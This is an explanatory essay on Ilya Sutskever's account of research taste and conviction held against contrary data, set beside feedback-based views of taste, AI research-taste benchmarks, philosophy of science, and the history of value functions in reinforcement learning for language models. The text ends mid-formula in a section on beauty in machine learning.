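# Ilya Sutskever on research taste: beauty, the brain and beliefs held against the data

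## What Sutskever said about research taste, and how it was received

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who helped build several of the systems that modern artificial intelligence is based on. In 2012, as a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, he co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, a neural network whose victory in the ImageNet image-recognition contest turned the field towards deep learning. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, became its chief scientist, and co-wrote the paper on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed how much a network improves with size. In 2024 he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a company that does research and sells no product. He has a reputation for backing the right idea early, an ability that researchers call taste.

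Research taste is a researcher's judgment in choosing problems, ideas and experiments before the results are in. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, a glossary entry on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, calls it an intuition that guides people towards productive research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark does not test the choice of problems, because it gives an AI model a fixed one. The model proposes experiments, and a separate program codes and runs them. The score compares the computing time the model needs with what the best human expert needed for the same result. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts. Since each run allows at most 40 hours of computing, the benchmark cannot test whether someone is right to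 stay with an idea for years. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a machine-learning researcher, includes deciding when to give up on an approach in his account of taste. In *Two rules for good research taste*, he describes taste as close to a bodily reaction, with a racing heart or a tightening throat when he meets a new idea.

### The closing answer

Dwarkesh Patel's final question in *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview released on 25 November 2025, was about research taste. He told Sutskever that people consider him to have the best taste in AI research, and asked what taste is and how he comes up with his ideas. Sutskever answered more narrowly, saying that he could comment for himself and that different people do it differently.

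Sutskever said that "an aesthetic of how AI should be" guides him, and that he gets it from thinking about how people are. He added that one has to think about people correctly, and that it is very easy to do so incorrectly. He explained the difference between correct and incorrect thinking only through examples.

Sutskever began with the artificial neuron, the unit that makes up every neural network. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the total. The brain has other features that could be copied, and Sutskever mentioned its various organs and its folds. He told Patel that the folds probably don't matter but that the neurons do, because there are many of them and because "it kind of feels right". This argument is weak, because the brain also contains roughly as many glial cells, which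 support and regulate the neurons, and hardly anyone builds artificial glia. The number of neurons alone can't justify copying them. Sutskever was also relying on the feeling that the choice was right, and he made no attempt to hide that.

He next wanted "some local learning rule" for the connections between neurons, because the brain plausibly has one. A local learning rule changes a connection using only information available at that connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. The textbook example is Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends fire together. This is the awkward item on the list, because backpropagation, the method that trained both AlexNet and GPT-3, isn't local. It compares the network's output with the right answer and carries the error backwards through all the layers, so the change to any one connection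 depends on distant parts of the network. In his first interview with Patel, in 2023, Sutskever said that neuroscientists are convinced the brain cannot implement backpropagation, because signals cross a synapse in only one direction. He added that someone who only wants to engineer a good system has no reason to use anything else.

He then named distributed representation, without arguing for it. A distributed representation codes each concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps code many concepts. Ten on-off units can represent up to 1,024 concepts this way, but only ten if each concept has its own unit. Similar concepts can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. His last example was that the brain learns from experience, so the neural net should too.

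Sutskever asked whether each of these features is fundamental. On this account, correct inspiration from the brain means borrowing what is fundamental to intelligence and leaving out what is incidental. The question is sensible, but he offered no method for answering it, and most of his examples are ideas that listeners already know succeeded.

He then said that he looks for ideas with beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain, and has "no room for ugliness". All four need to be present at the same time, and the more they are present, the more confident a researcher can be in what he called a "top-down belief", a conviction about how things must be that comes from general considerations rather than the latest experiment. Sutskever gave no formula, but the qualities combine more like a product than a sum, because the others can't make up for one that is missing. This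 rules out both a faithful copy of some messy piece of neural anatomy and beautiful mathematics with no counterpart in how people learn.

Sutskever told Patel that a top-down belief is "the thing that sustains you when the experiments contradict you". His reason is that a correct idea can fail because of a bug the researcher doesn't know about. Someone who always trusts the data will abandon some correct ideas, while someone with a top-down belief can say that "something like this has to work" and keep debugging. "Something like this" refers to a family of ideas, so the belief can survive even if one version fails for good. By this point he had also switched from "me" to "you", which turned a description of his own habits into advice.

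Patel closed the interview without asking the obvious follow-up questions. Sutskever did not say what beauty consists of, or how it differs from the simplicity and elegance he listed with it. He also did not say how to recognise correct inspiration before the idea has worked. The most serious gap for a working researcher is that he did not say when to give up.

### Conviction elsewhere in the interview

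Earlier parts of the conversation fill a little of that gap, since Sutskever reasons from people and brains throughout. He expects AI developers to make much more use of value functions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. As part of his case, Sutskever described a patient he had read about who lost all emotion through brain damage and afterwards took hours to decide which socks to wear. He suggested that emotions shape the human value function. Patel noted, however, that the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had suggested that such estimates may be hard to learn over long chains of reasoning. Sutskever held to his top-down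 belief despite this negative result from another group, replying that it sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that it might be difficult, but deep learning could do it.

Later, to explain how evolution makes people care about something as abstract as their standing in society, he guessed that the genome specifies a fixed location in the brain and makes people care about whatever fires there. He then rejected the idea, telling Patel, "It would have been cool if it was true, but it's not." He pointed out that some people who lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood still have all the usual regions, which have moved into the remaining half, so the locations cannot be fixed.

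The two episodes are compatible. The surgical evidence directly contradicts the guess and could not have come from a coding bug, whereas a disappointing training run can have many causes. Perhaps this is how Sutskever distinguishes evidence that should end a belief from evidence that a researcher may hold out against, though he did not say so.

### The age of research

Sutskever's answer about taste matters more in light of the interview's main thesis, that the field is back to research, "just with big computers". He described the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. In the scaling years, companies could get a better model by putting more data and more computing power into a bigger network. He told Patel that they loved this recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the data for pre-training, the stage in which a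 model learns from a huge body of text, will run out, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Sutskever said scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas". He thinks good ideas can be shown to work without the largest machines. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

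If ideas are scarce, the ability to choose among them matters more than it did. Still, his picture of research is slightly at odds with his picture of taste. He recalled that in the earlier age people tried this and that until something interesting happened, and he expects a return to that. Such tinkering requires no conviction about how things must be. The natural way to reconcile the two is to let anyone try many things with few resources and to use the top-down belief to decide which failures deserve another month of work. He also has a stake in the thesis, since SSI had raised $3 billion, less than its largest rivals, and has staked that money on its own technical approach.

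The part of that approach he disclosed follows the same pattern as his examples. Current models, he said, generalize "dramatically worse than people". He argued that evolution might explain why people see and move so well, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but that it can hardly explain their ability in mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people must have a better way of learning in general, and that their existence proves such a way is possible. Sutskever told Patel that he has opinions about the principle involved but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He was more guarded about the outcome than his remarks on belief would suggest, and called SSI an attempt to investigate some promising ideas and see whether they are indeed promising.

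His emphasis was different two years earlier, in 2023, when he told Patel that coming up with whole new ideas is "a modest part of the work". The main activity, he said, is understanding what is going on inside the network, what could have caused an unexpected result, and which experiment to run next. He called the ImageNet breakthrough "a new understanding of very old things". The difference between the two interviews is mainly one of emphasis. In 2023 he also said that a lot of time does go into new ideas, and in both interviews he describes research as working from old material and seeing which part of it is essential. He was already speaking in 2023 of an art of being inspired by the brain correctly. He warned that researchers easily latch on to a non-essential quality, and gave the artificial neuron as the case where the inspiration was fruitful.

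In 2025 Sutskever added beauty to his account of research taste, along with the idea that a researcher can hold a belief against the data. He had previously treated an unexpected result only as something to understand. The change may owe a good deal to the question Patel asked him. In 2023, looking back on his aggressive mid-2010s predictions for deep learning, he had told Patel that maybe he believed them "only 50% on the inside". That tempers his 2025 remark about holding out against the data, because it suggests that a belief can sustain years of work without being close to certain.

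### Responses

Most commentary skipped Sutskever's answer about taste. The Decoder's news report *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* lists as its key points the end of scaling, the uneven abilities of current models, emotions as a value function, and SSI's plans and funding. When Patel returned to the conversation in December 2025, while talking with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, he took up the puzzle of how the genome encodes desires. Forum writers argued about timelines, SSI's secrecy and how little of a plan Sutskever offered for making superintelligence safe. One blogger reprinted the whole taste answer because it seemed important. His only comment was that his own version of taste is substantially different, which Sutskever had allowed for.

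Grudzień (2025), in *The Ilya Sutskever interview*, is one of the few who discussed the passage. He listed his takeaways from least to most controversial and put taste second, so he apparently saw little to dispute, and he recognised the dilemma about debugging as one that every researcher faces. He summarised Sutskever's view as the claim that whatever works in the human brain should work in computers too. This summary omits beauty and also the word "correctly", which is essential to Sutskever's answer. Sutskever's point was that an imitator should ignore much of the brain, including its folds. Taken literally, Grudzień's version would imply that the folds are worth copying too.

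Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, a blog post from the end of 2025, groups taste with value functions, as part of how humans judge the worth of outcomes and something AI systems will also need. This is a different subject from how a scientist picks ideas, but a top-down belief works much like a value function. An agent uses a value function to judge its progress before a task ends, and a researcher can use a top-down belief similarly during a project. However, an agent learns its value function from outcomes, while Sutskever wants the belief to hold even when outcomes go against it.

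Critics have objected outright to his reasoning from the brain more than to his account of taste. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he argued that a large ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. The argument depends on artificial neurons being roughly equivalent to biological ones, which critics have called far too simple. Sutskever partly agrees. He told Patel that human neurons may do more computing than people think, and that if so, matching human learning could be harder. It would also mean that the artificial neuron, his favourite example of correct inspiration from the brain, left out something fundamental.

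The closest parallel to the passage is in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), which does not cite it. Du and Chung built an environment in which six AI agents choose research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Each agent must periodically answer one of eleven self-review prompts. In the prompt on research taste, Du and Chung explain that a "top-down heuristic" often shapes taste, give Hinton's belief that AI should learn from the brain as the example, and ask for a policy to keep the agent's taste from being "abandoned after the next failed experiment". Hinton taught Sutskever, so the passage and the prompt may simply share him as a source.

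Another prompt in the set has the agent check whether it is hopping between directions after a few failures or is stuck in a futile one, and design a rule for when to change course, which Sutskever did not provide. With these reviews and a supervising agent that refuses most early changes of direction, Du and Chung's agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings of a published paper they had not seen, compared with 57.9% without either. The comparison covers one task, with three runs per condition, and removes both mechanisms at once. It gives some support to persistence in general, but none specifically to the advice about taste.

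## The view that taste is trained by feedback

### Taste as a learned intuition

Researchers who write advice for newcomers mostly describe taste as something people learn from results. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind and mentors junior researchers, has developed this view in detail. He uses "taste" to mean the intuitions and judgments behind all of a project's open-ended decisions, such as which problem to choose, which anomaly to chase or which experiment will settle a question. He grants that talent plays a part but denies that taste is mystical or innate. He compares it to a neural network, which starts with bad guesses and improves as it sees more examples.

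The comparison also explains why taste is hard to acquire, since research supplies so few examples. Nanda separates tactical decisions from strategic ones by how long feedback takes. Someone who designs an experiment or interprets a plot often finds out within minutes or days whether the decision was good. Someone who chooses a project may wait months or years, and by then luck and execution have also affected the result, which makes the choice harder to judge. Nanda therefore expects beginners to learn tactics first while they rely on a mentor for strategy. Sutskever's reputation rests largely on strategic bets. Even a long career contains few of these, so it is hard to tell good judgment from luck.

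Small differences in judgment matter because they compound. Suppose a project depends on five decisions, and any wrong one ruins it. A researcher who gets each decision right nine times in ten will succeed on 59% of such projects, while one who is right seven times in ten will succeed on only 17%.

Nanda's methods for learning faeither produce more data or get more out of each example. He considers a mentor the best source of data. Before asking the mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts the answer and the reasons for it, then studies any differences. Nanda also tells students to repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. Papers can serve the same purpose if the reader guesses the methods and results before reading on, though researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures. For their own projects, he advises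 students to write down predictions in advance and later ask whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgment.

### Cheaper verdicts

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped found Nanda's field, had identified the same problem in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher finds out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. Most of Olah's exercises aim to provide far more feedback, though of lower quality.

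In the first exercise, the student lists research ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, then thinks over the ratings that seem wrong and discusses those ideas with the mentor. The second exercise uses other people's work. Someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they can try, and other groups will eventually publish some of them. Olah admits that this can hurt, but it lets the student compare the result with what they expected without doing the work themselves. In another exercise, the student lists ways their community's taste has been wrong in the last few years, finds a neighbouring school with different taste, and writes out the strongest version of that school's view.

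Some researchers who responded to Olah distrusted relying on mentors. Christian Szegedy, a deep-learning researcher, said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that people had called most of his best work useless or uninteresting at first. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also thought that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. His reply is fair, but the first exercise still teaches a student to predict the mentor's ratings, which helps with research only as far as the mentor is right.

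### Attractive equations and early tests

Adrià Garriga-Alonso contrasts most directly with Sutskever because he treats mathematical beauty as a hazard. In *Two rules for good research taste*, he warns against methods with attractive equations, which he thinks can hold researchers' interest without ever making correct predictions. He spent years on Bayesian machine learning, which assigns probabilities to the possible settings of a network's connections, whereas ordinary training settles on one. Part of its appeal is a philosophical argument that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garriga-Alonso learned nearly all of the field's methods and concluded that it would never work. He thinks there is little evidence that it improves on ordinary deep learning.

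His first rule is that theory should not run ahead of experiments. He rejects a direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has "promise" but no impressive results. His second is to distrust anything that emerges only when some quantity becomes infinite, because real quantities are at most very large. One of his examples is the proof that a certain sampling method gives the right average after infinitely many steps, which doesn't show whether a million steps are enough. He concedes that the theory of infinitely wide neural networks, which breaks the second rule, led to a useful way to set up training for real ones.

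Garriga-Alonso's own history complicates the first rule. He chose Bayesian methods because PILCO, which estimated its own uncertainty, was then the only successful algorithm that learned a model of its surroundings and used it to decide how to act. He was following experimental feedback as well as beauty, but PILCO's success turned out to be close to a one-off, and he had drawn too general a lesson from it.

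Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, advises people to "touch reality" as early as possible, by which he means getting a concrete answer about whether a belief is right, usually from an experiment and sometimes from a proof. Writing code is not enough in itself. Chan recommends first testing whatever is most likely to make the project fail, using the smallest example that could show the idea to be right and stand-ins for the difficult parts. For example, a researcher could start with human debaters to test a scheme in which language models debate one another.

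One of Chan's own failures began with something very like a top-down belief. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on networks with a tree-shaped structure, because it seemed clear to him that language should be tree-shaped. Software problems took up most of that time, so he ran few experiments, and he now regards the idea as wrong. A defender of Sutskever could reply that "something like this" did work, though without the trees Chan had believed in, because his networks also used attention, which is central to the transformer.

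Scott Emmons, another researcher, objected that small tests can mislead in deep learning, where an improvement on a toy problem often disappears on a real one. Chan accepted the point. The objection is a problem for the feedback-driven view in general, because quick feedback trains good judgment only if it predicts what slower feedback would show.

These four writers are also not fully independent of one another. Garriga-Alonso learned the term "research taste" from Olah and gave Chan feedback on a draft, and Nanda works in the field that Olah helped to found. Their agreement may partly reflect the taste of one community, a risk that Olah's exercise about neighbouring schools addresses.

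### The room they leave for conviction

Nanda lists conviction among the ingredients of taste, along with intuition, a conceptual framework and a sense of the field's big picture. He calls belief in a direction and resilience to negative results "often instrumentally useful for perseverance", so he values conviction because it keeps people working, not as evidence that they are right. He warns that people generally reach conviction long before they have correct intuitions. His ideal is "strategic conviction", working with confidence but regularly stepping back, and changing course if the evidence warrants it. Overconfidence in beginners worries him less, because they learn a lot from watching an exciting idea fail.

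Nanda is drawn to beauty too, and describes wanting to believe a beautiful hypothesis that feels uncertain. He then looks for the source of his discomfort and designs an experiment to target it. Sutskever instead draws confidence from beauty and his other three marks, and relies on that confidence to get through bad results.

Garriga-Alonso allows a broader exception. He tells researchers to build on methods that clearly work, unless they have strong results for something new or "a good intuition" that it will succeed. Sutskever could claim such an intuition, but so could an enthusiast for Bayesian methods, and the exception offers no way to distinguish between them. Chan also recognises the opposite mistake to the one he attacks. He thinks researchers in academia and industry are often too reluctant to form detailed models of why their methods behave as they do.

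### Testing judgment before the results are in

Asking a mentor makes sense only if experts can judge an untested idea. Baig, Joren and Benton collected evidence on this in August 2026 while building a benchmark for AI models (*TASTE*, 2026). They had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model being tested has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

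The researchers' initial preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49% across all levels of confidence. It was clear, at 68%, only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of a possible four, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They put human agreement with the resulting labels at 77%.

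This counts against doing Olah's first exercise by collecting a mentor's ratings without discussing them. However, the raters had only six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so a senior mentor might do better. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Even so, a student would benefit from asking how sure the mentor is.

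Recordings of the discussions give some support to the view that taste is trained by feedback. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements, the largest share, to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments can correct these expectations. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment will settle. In 17% of cases, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal.

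The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. That is barely above chance, because random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. On those 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Because of these two findings, Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

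The gap between 60% and 77% makes people look better than they are, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers were confident after talking to a colleague. When a reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected, a co-author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than two researchers who have discussed the question.

More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, so a model that avoided a mistake the experts shared would lose points. Jaffe and Sherburn point out this limit and instead score models by their experimental results. By that measure, the best model beats the human experts. The contrast fits Nanda's distinction, since Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks give quick, clear feedback, while choosing between proposals gives none. But the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to show that feedback explains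 the different results.

A variation on their experiment comes closer to testing that. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method, so models had to build their own measure of progress. One model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts could see the scores when they did the tasks, so it is unknown how much less efficient people would be without them.

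Quick feedback did not lead to new kinds of ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models chose to submit, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions also contained none, and 72% of those submissions combined known methods.

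## A bug or a wrong idea: what a failed experiment shows

### What an experiment tests

Researchers can learn from feedback only if they can tell what a result means. When a correct idea fails because of an undetected bug, as in Sutskever's example, they can't tell, because a wrong idea could have produced the same poor result.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. To get a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist must also assume that the instruments work, that nothing is disturbing the measurement, and that various other theories are true. If the prediction fails, the physicist knows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers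 found Neptune in 1846 close to where he said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one, and in 1915 Einstein showed that the error was in Newton's theory.

Duhem thought scientists need "good sense", which sounds much like taste, to decide which assumption to drop. So he would have agreed with Sutskever that data alone can't settle the matter. But he also used the idea to explain why scientists give up a theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot stopped defending the theory that light consists of particles after Léon Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water. Duhem said logic didn't force Biot to give in, but that Biot would have lacked good sense if he had held out longer.

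The problem is acute in machine learning because faulty code often still trains a model, just a worse one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an example in 2019. A programmer mirrors some training images to get more data but forgets to mirror the labels. The network may learn to recognise mirrored images and correct for them, so the program doesn't crash and the score is only lower than it should be. The data, settings and scale of a test can also hide faults.

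The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose early reinforcement learning runs often crashed or improved slowly. The developers blamed the algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it and trying new variants. When they audited a sample of the model's attempts at tasks, they found that about 16% contained a failure of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the model worked. One type of bug gave the wrong verdict on 6–7% of samples, so the model was learning from false rewards. After the developers fixed most of these faults, training collapses became about ten times rarer.

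### How far a belief should fall

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much a failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a right idea fails its first test with probability 0.4, because of bugs, and a wrong idea fails with probability 0.95. A believer starts with a prior of 0.8, meaning that they give the idea an 80% chance before the test. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the failure:

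(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.32 / 0.51 ≈ 0.63

A sceptic with a prior of 0.3 falls to about 0.15. The sceptic and the believer have both responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the believer should still think the idea is probably right. It can therefore be rational to keep a conviction after a first failure, as Sutskever claims.

The researchers then check the code, which lowers the probability that a right idea would fail the test to 0.2. If a second test fails as well, the believer's confidence in the idea drops to about 0.26 and the sceptic's to about 0.04. The first failure multiplied the odds in favour of the idea by about 0.42, and the second by about 0.21. The more thoroughly someone has ruled out bugs, the more the next failure should count against the idea. Someone who has debugged for months without success and is still as confident as on the first day is ignoring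 evidence.

This calculation assumes the second test is new. The researchers would learn nothing from rerunning the same code with the same bug. If they find a bug that would have made any idea fail, the first failure no longer counts and the believer can return to 0.8. This is a good reason to keep debugging after a failure. Successes need checking too, because bugs can make a wrong idea look right, and a researcher who checks the code only after bad results will miss them.

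Whether to continue depends on how useful the idea would be if it worked, as well as on the posterior. A 26% chance of finding something as useful as the transformer could justify another year of work, but the same chance of slightly faster training probably couldn't. The believer's advantage also depends on good grounds for the 0.8, and Sutskever thinks beauty and the brain can provide them.

### A candidate for a stopping rule

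Sutskever gives no rule for when to stop, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who worked on this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, offers a possible one. He judged whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses. The members of a programme refuse to give up its "hard core", and when a prediction fails they adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. Sutskever's belief that "something like this has to work" fits the description of a hard core, and the particular design, code and settings are the parts he would adjust. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if its members only explain failures away afterwards.

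By this standard, a researcher who blames a bug for a failed experiment should name the suspected bug, say what else it would cause, and predict what will change once it is fixed. KAT-Coder's developers did roughly this. They traced bad rewards to particular faults, and training became more stable after they fixed those faults.

Lakatos's distinction has a known weakness, which is that it sets no deadline. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and that someone may rationally stay with it if they admit its poor record. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that standards without a time limit rule nothing out. Lakatos himself discussed William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, counted against the idea for roughly a century, until scientists discovered that natural chlorine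 is a mixture of two kinds of atom. Prout's idea was close to right and the samples were at fault, but a chemist who persisted with it in 1850 would have died before this was known. Researchers can use the distinction to see that the last six months went badly, but not to decide whether to spend another six.

### Value functions after R1

Sutskever's exchange with Patel about value functions involves a real negative result, so later work can test his reply. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and rewards each by how it compares with the group's average. Every token, or word fragment, in an answer gets the same credit. An older method, PPO, trains a second network as a value function, so it can credit individual steps.

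Patel had the gist of DeepSeek's argument right. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) called predicting the final reward from a partial answer "inherently difficult", especially when a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The team's experimental results were less discouraging than this suggests. On mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the setting λ at its usual 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1. The team preferred GRPO because it needs less memory, computing and tuning. These results show that value functions were inconvenient to use, but are far from showing that deep learning can't learn them.

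*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) had explained much of the problem eight months before the interview. The first fault was setting λ below 1, which makes training rely partly on the value function's intermediate estimates. When λ is 0.95, the reward signal shrinks by 5% with each token it travels back from the end of the answer. Less than 1% is left after 100 tokens, and reasoning models write thousands. The second fault was that developers usually started the value function from a network trained to score finished answers, which scored unfinished ones too low. The resulting errors favoured early tokens, so the model learned to write shorter answers and reasoned less. Correcting both faults raised PPO's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, from 5.6 to 49.0. Anyone who had rejected value functions because of the 5.6 would have made the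 mistake Sutskever describes.

DeepSeek's worry still had some basis. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary value functions with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The larger ones were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between repetitions. Shan and colleagues suspected that some estimates need more steps of computation than a network of any size can perform in a single pass. They built a value function that reasons in writing before it gives a number, and its errors fell as its size increased. A model trained with it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% for Yuan and colleagues' repaired PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. The gain is modest, and each round of training uses about 2.1 times as much computing as standard PPO.

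In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) made the value function's task easier by giving it information hidden from the model in training. On Sudoku, for example, they gave it the solved grid. Without the grid, it would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a single move, which is close to DeepSeek's complaint. This version did best in all four of their experiments, though they ran each only two or three times.

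In 2026, several teams used value functions to train agents on long tasks, as Sutskever had expected. The KAT-Coder developers did so, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces GRPO's groups of attempts with single attempts and a better-trained value function. *T1* (2026), a report on an agent for long computer tasks, describes trying GRPO first. The agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20, so the developers switched to PPO. They also had theoretical reasons, including that a group provides no signal if all its attempts fail. But two early measurements are weak evidence against GRPO, and a defender of the method could use Sutskever's argument that a bug may have caused the lack of improvement.

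*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, found no overall winner across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update used few attempts, because its value function reduced the noise in the learning signal. With more attempts per update, the noise averaged out and GRPO often caught up. On command-line tasks, PPO matched one of GRPO's results with about a quarter of the computing, 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size the methods tied, and GRPO needed 18–29% less computing. Wei and colleagues trained only once per setting on these tasks, so the exact figures may not hold up.

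Sutskever had also told Patel that value functions only speed up learning, and that developers could get the same results without them. That more careful statement fits the results fairly well, except that GRPO was more efficient at large budgets. He was right that value functions would be useful, but faith in deep learning didn't reveal either fault in PPO. His claim that there is nothing deep learning can't do also means that no failure could count against the belief. Yuan and colleagues and Shan and colleagues named a cause and showed that removing it helped, which is what Lakatos asks for. Sutskever's confidence might lead someone to look for such causes, but one good outcome is little evidence that such confidence is usually justified.

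### The idea he gave up

Sutskever treated one of his own ideas very differently. He had guessed that the genome encodes desires by brain location. His reason was that neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, so those that work together form regions, and these regions lie in much the same place from person to person. Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual area. Sutskever agreed, added the stronger evidence from people who lost half of their brain in childhood, and dropped the idea.

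In the terms of the worked example, he thought a right idea would almost never have produced this observation. A failure that a right idea would produce only 1% of the time lowers even the believer's probability that the idea is right from 0.8 to about 0.04.

Duhem's point also applies here, because Sutskever could have rescued the idea. The two halves of the brain are roughly mirror images, so he could have supposed that the genome marks matching spots in both and that one is enough. He didn't try, which may have been good sense by Duhem's standard. But the guess was also easy to abandon, because he had offered it as speculation and said in advance that it was probably false. His career, by contrast, rests on deep learning. We therefore can't tell from the two episodes whether he responds to the quality of the evidence or to how much he has invested in the belief.

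### A field with different convictions

Persistence can help a field even when the person who persists is unlikely to benefit. Patel asked what the world would gain from many copies of Sutskever, since some people who forecast rapid AI progress imagine a million of them on a server. Sutskever expected diminishing returns and said, "People who think differently, that's what you want."

The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out the reasoning in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers have a 60% chance of solving a problem if they all take the most promising approach. If two of them switch to a rival approach, the first approach's chance might fall only to 58%, while the rival gets a 20% chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 66%. The field does better when the researchers split up, but if everyone chose the approach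 most likely to work, nobody would try the rival.

Kitcher argued that ambition can produce the split, because a scientist has a better chance of winning the credit where fewer people are competing. Sutskever made a similar point to Patel about AI agents, saying that the natural response to competition is to try to be different. Different convictions can have the same effect. In the worked example, the sceptic has good reason to abandon the approach after the first failure, while the believer continues with it for at least one more test. Value functions had a similar history. According to Wei and colleagues, most open-source developers dropped them after R1, but a few groups kept working on them and found out what had gone wrong.

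Kitcher's argument justifies having some stubborn researchers, but it gives none of them a reason to think they are right. Someone can work on the rival approach while believing it has a 20% chance of working. The field benefits only if these researchers are stubborn about different things. If many of them adopted Sutskever's convictions because of his reputation for taste, they would be close to copies of him, which he thought would add little.

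## Whether beauty and likeness to the brain predict what works

The believer's starting figure of 0.8 in the worked example is justified only if beauty and likeness to the brain help predict which ideas work. If they don't, the believer should have started with the same figure as the sceptic.

### Beauty as stored experience

The statistician Benjamin Bloem-Reddy is one of the few people who have asked whether beauty should matter in machine learning. His *Beauty in Machine Learning*, drafted for a workshop in 2021, starts from a psychological theory that people like what their minds process easily, such as simple and symmetrical things. Simplicity and symmetry can both measurably help in machine learning.

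The benefit of simplicity comes from a theorem. Suppose a program picks a rule that takes k bits to write down because it fits n examples well. With 95% confidence, the rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the old ones by at most

√((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

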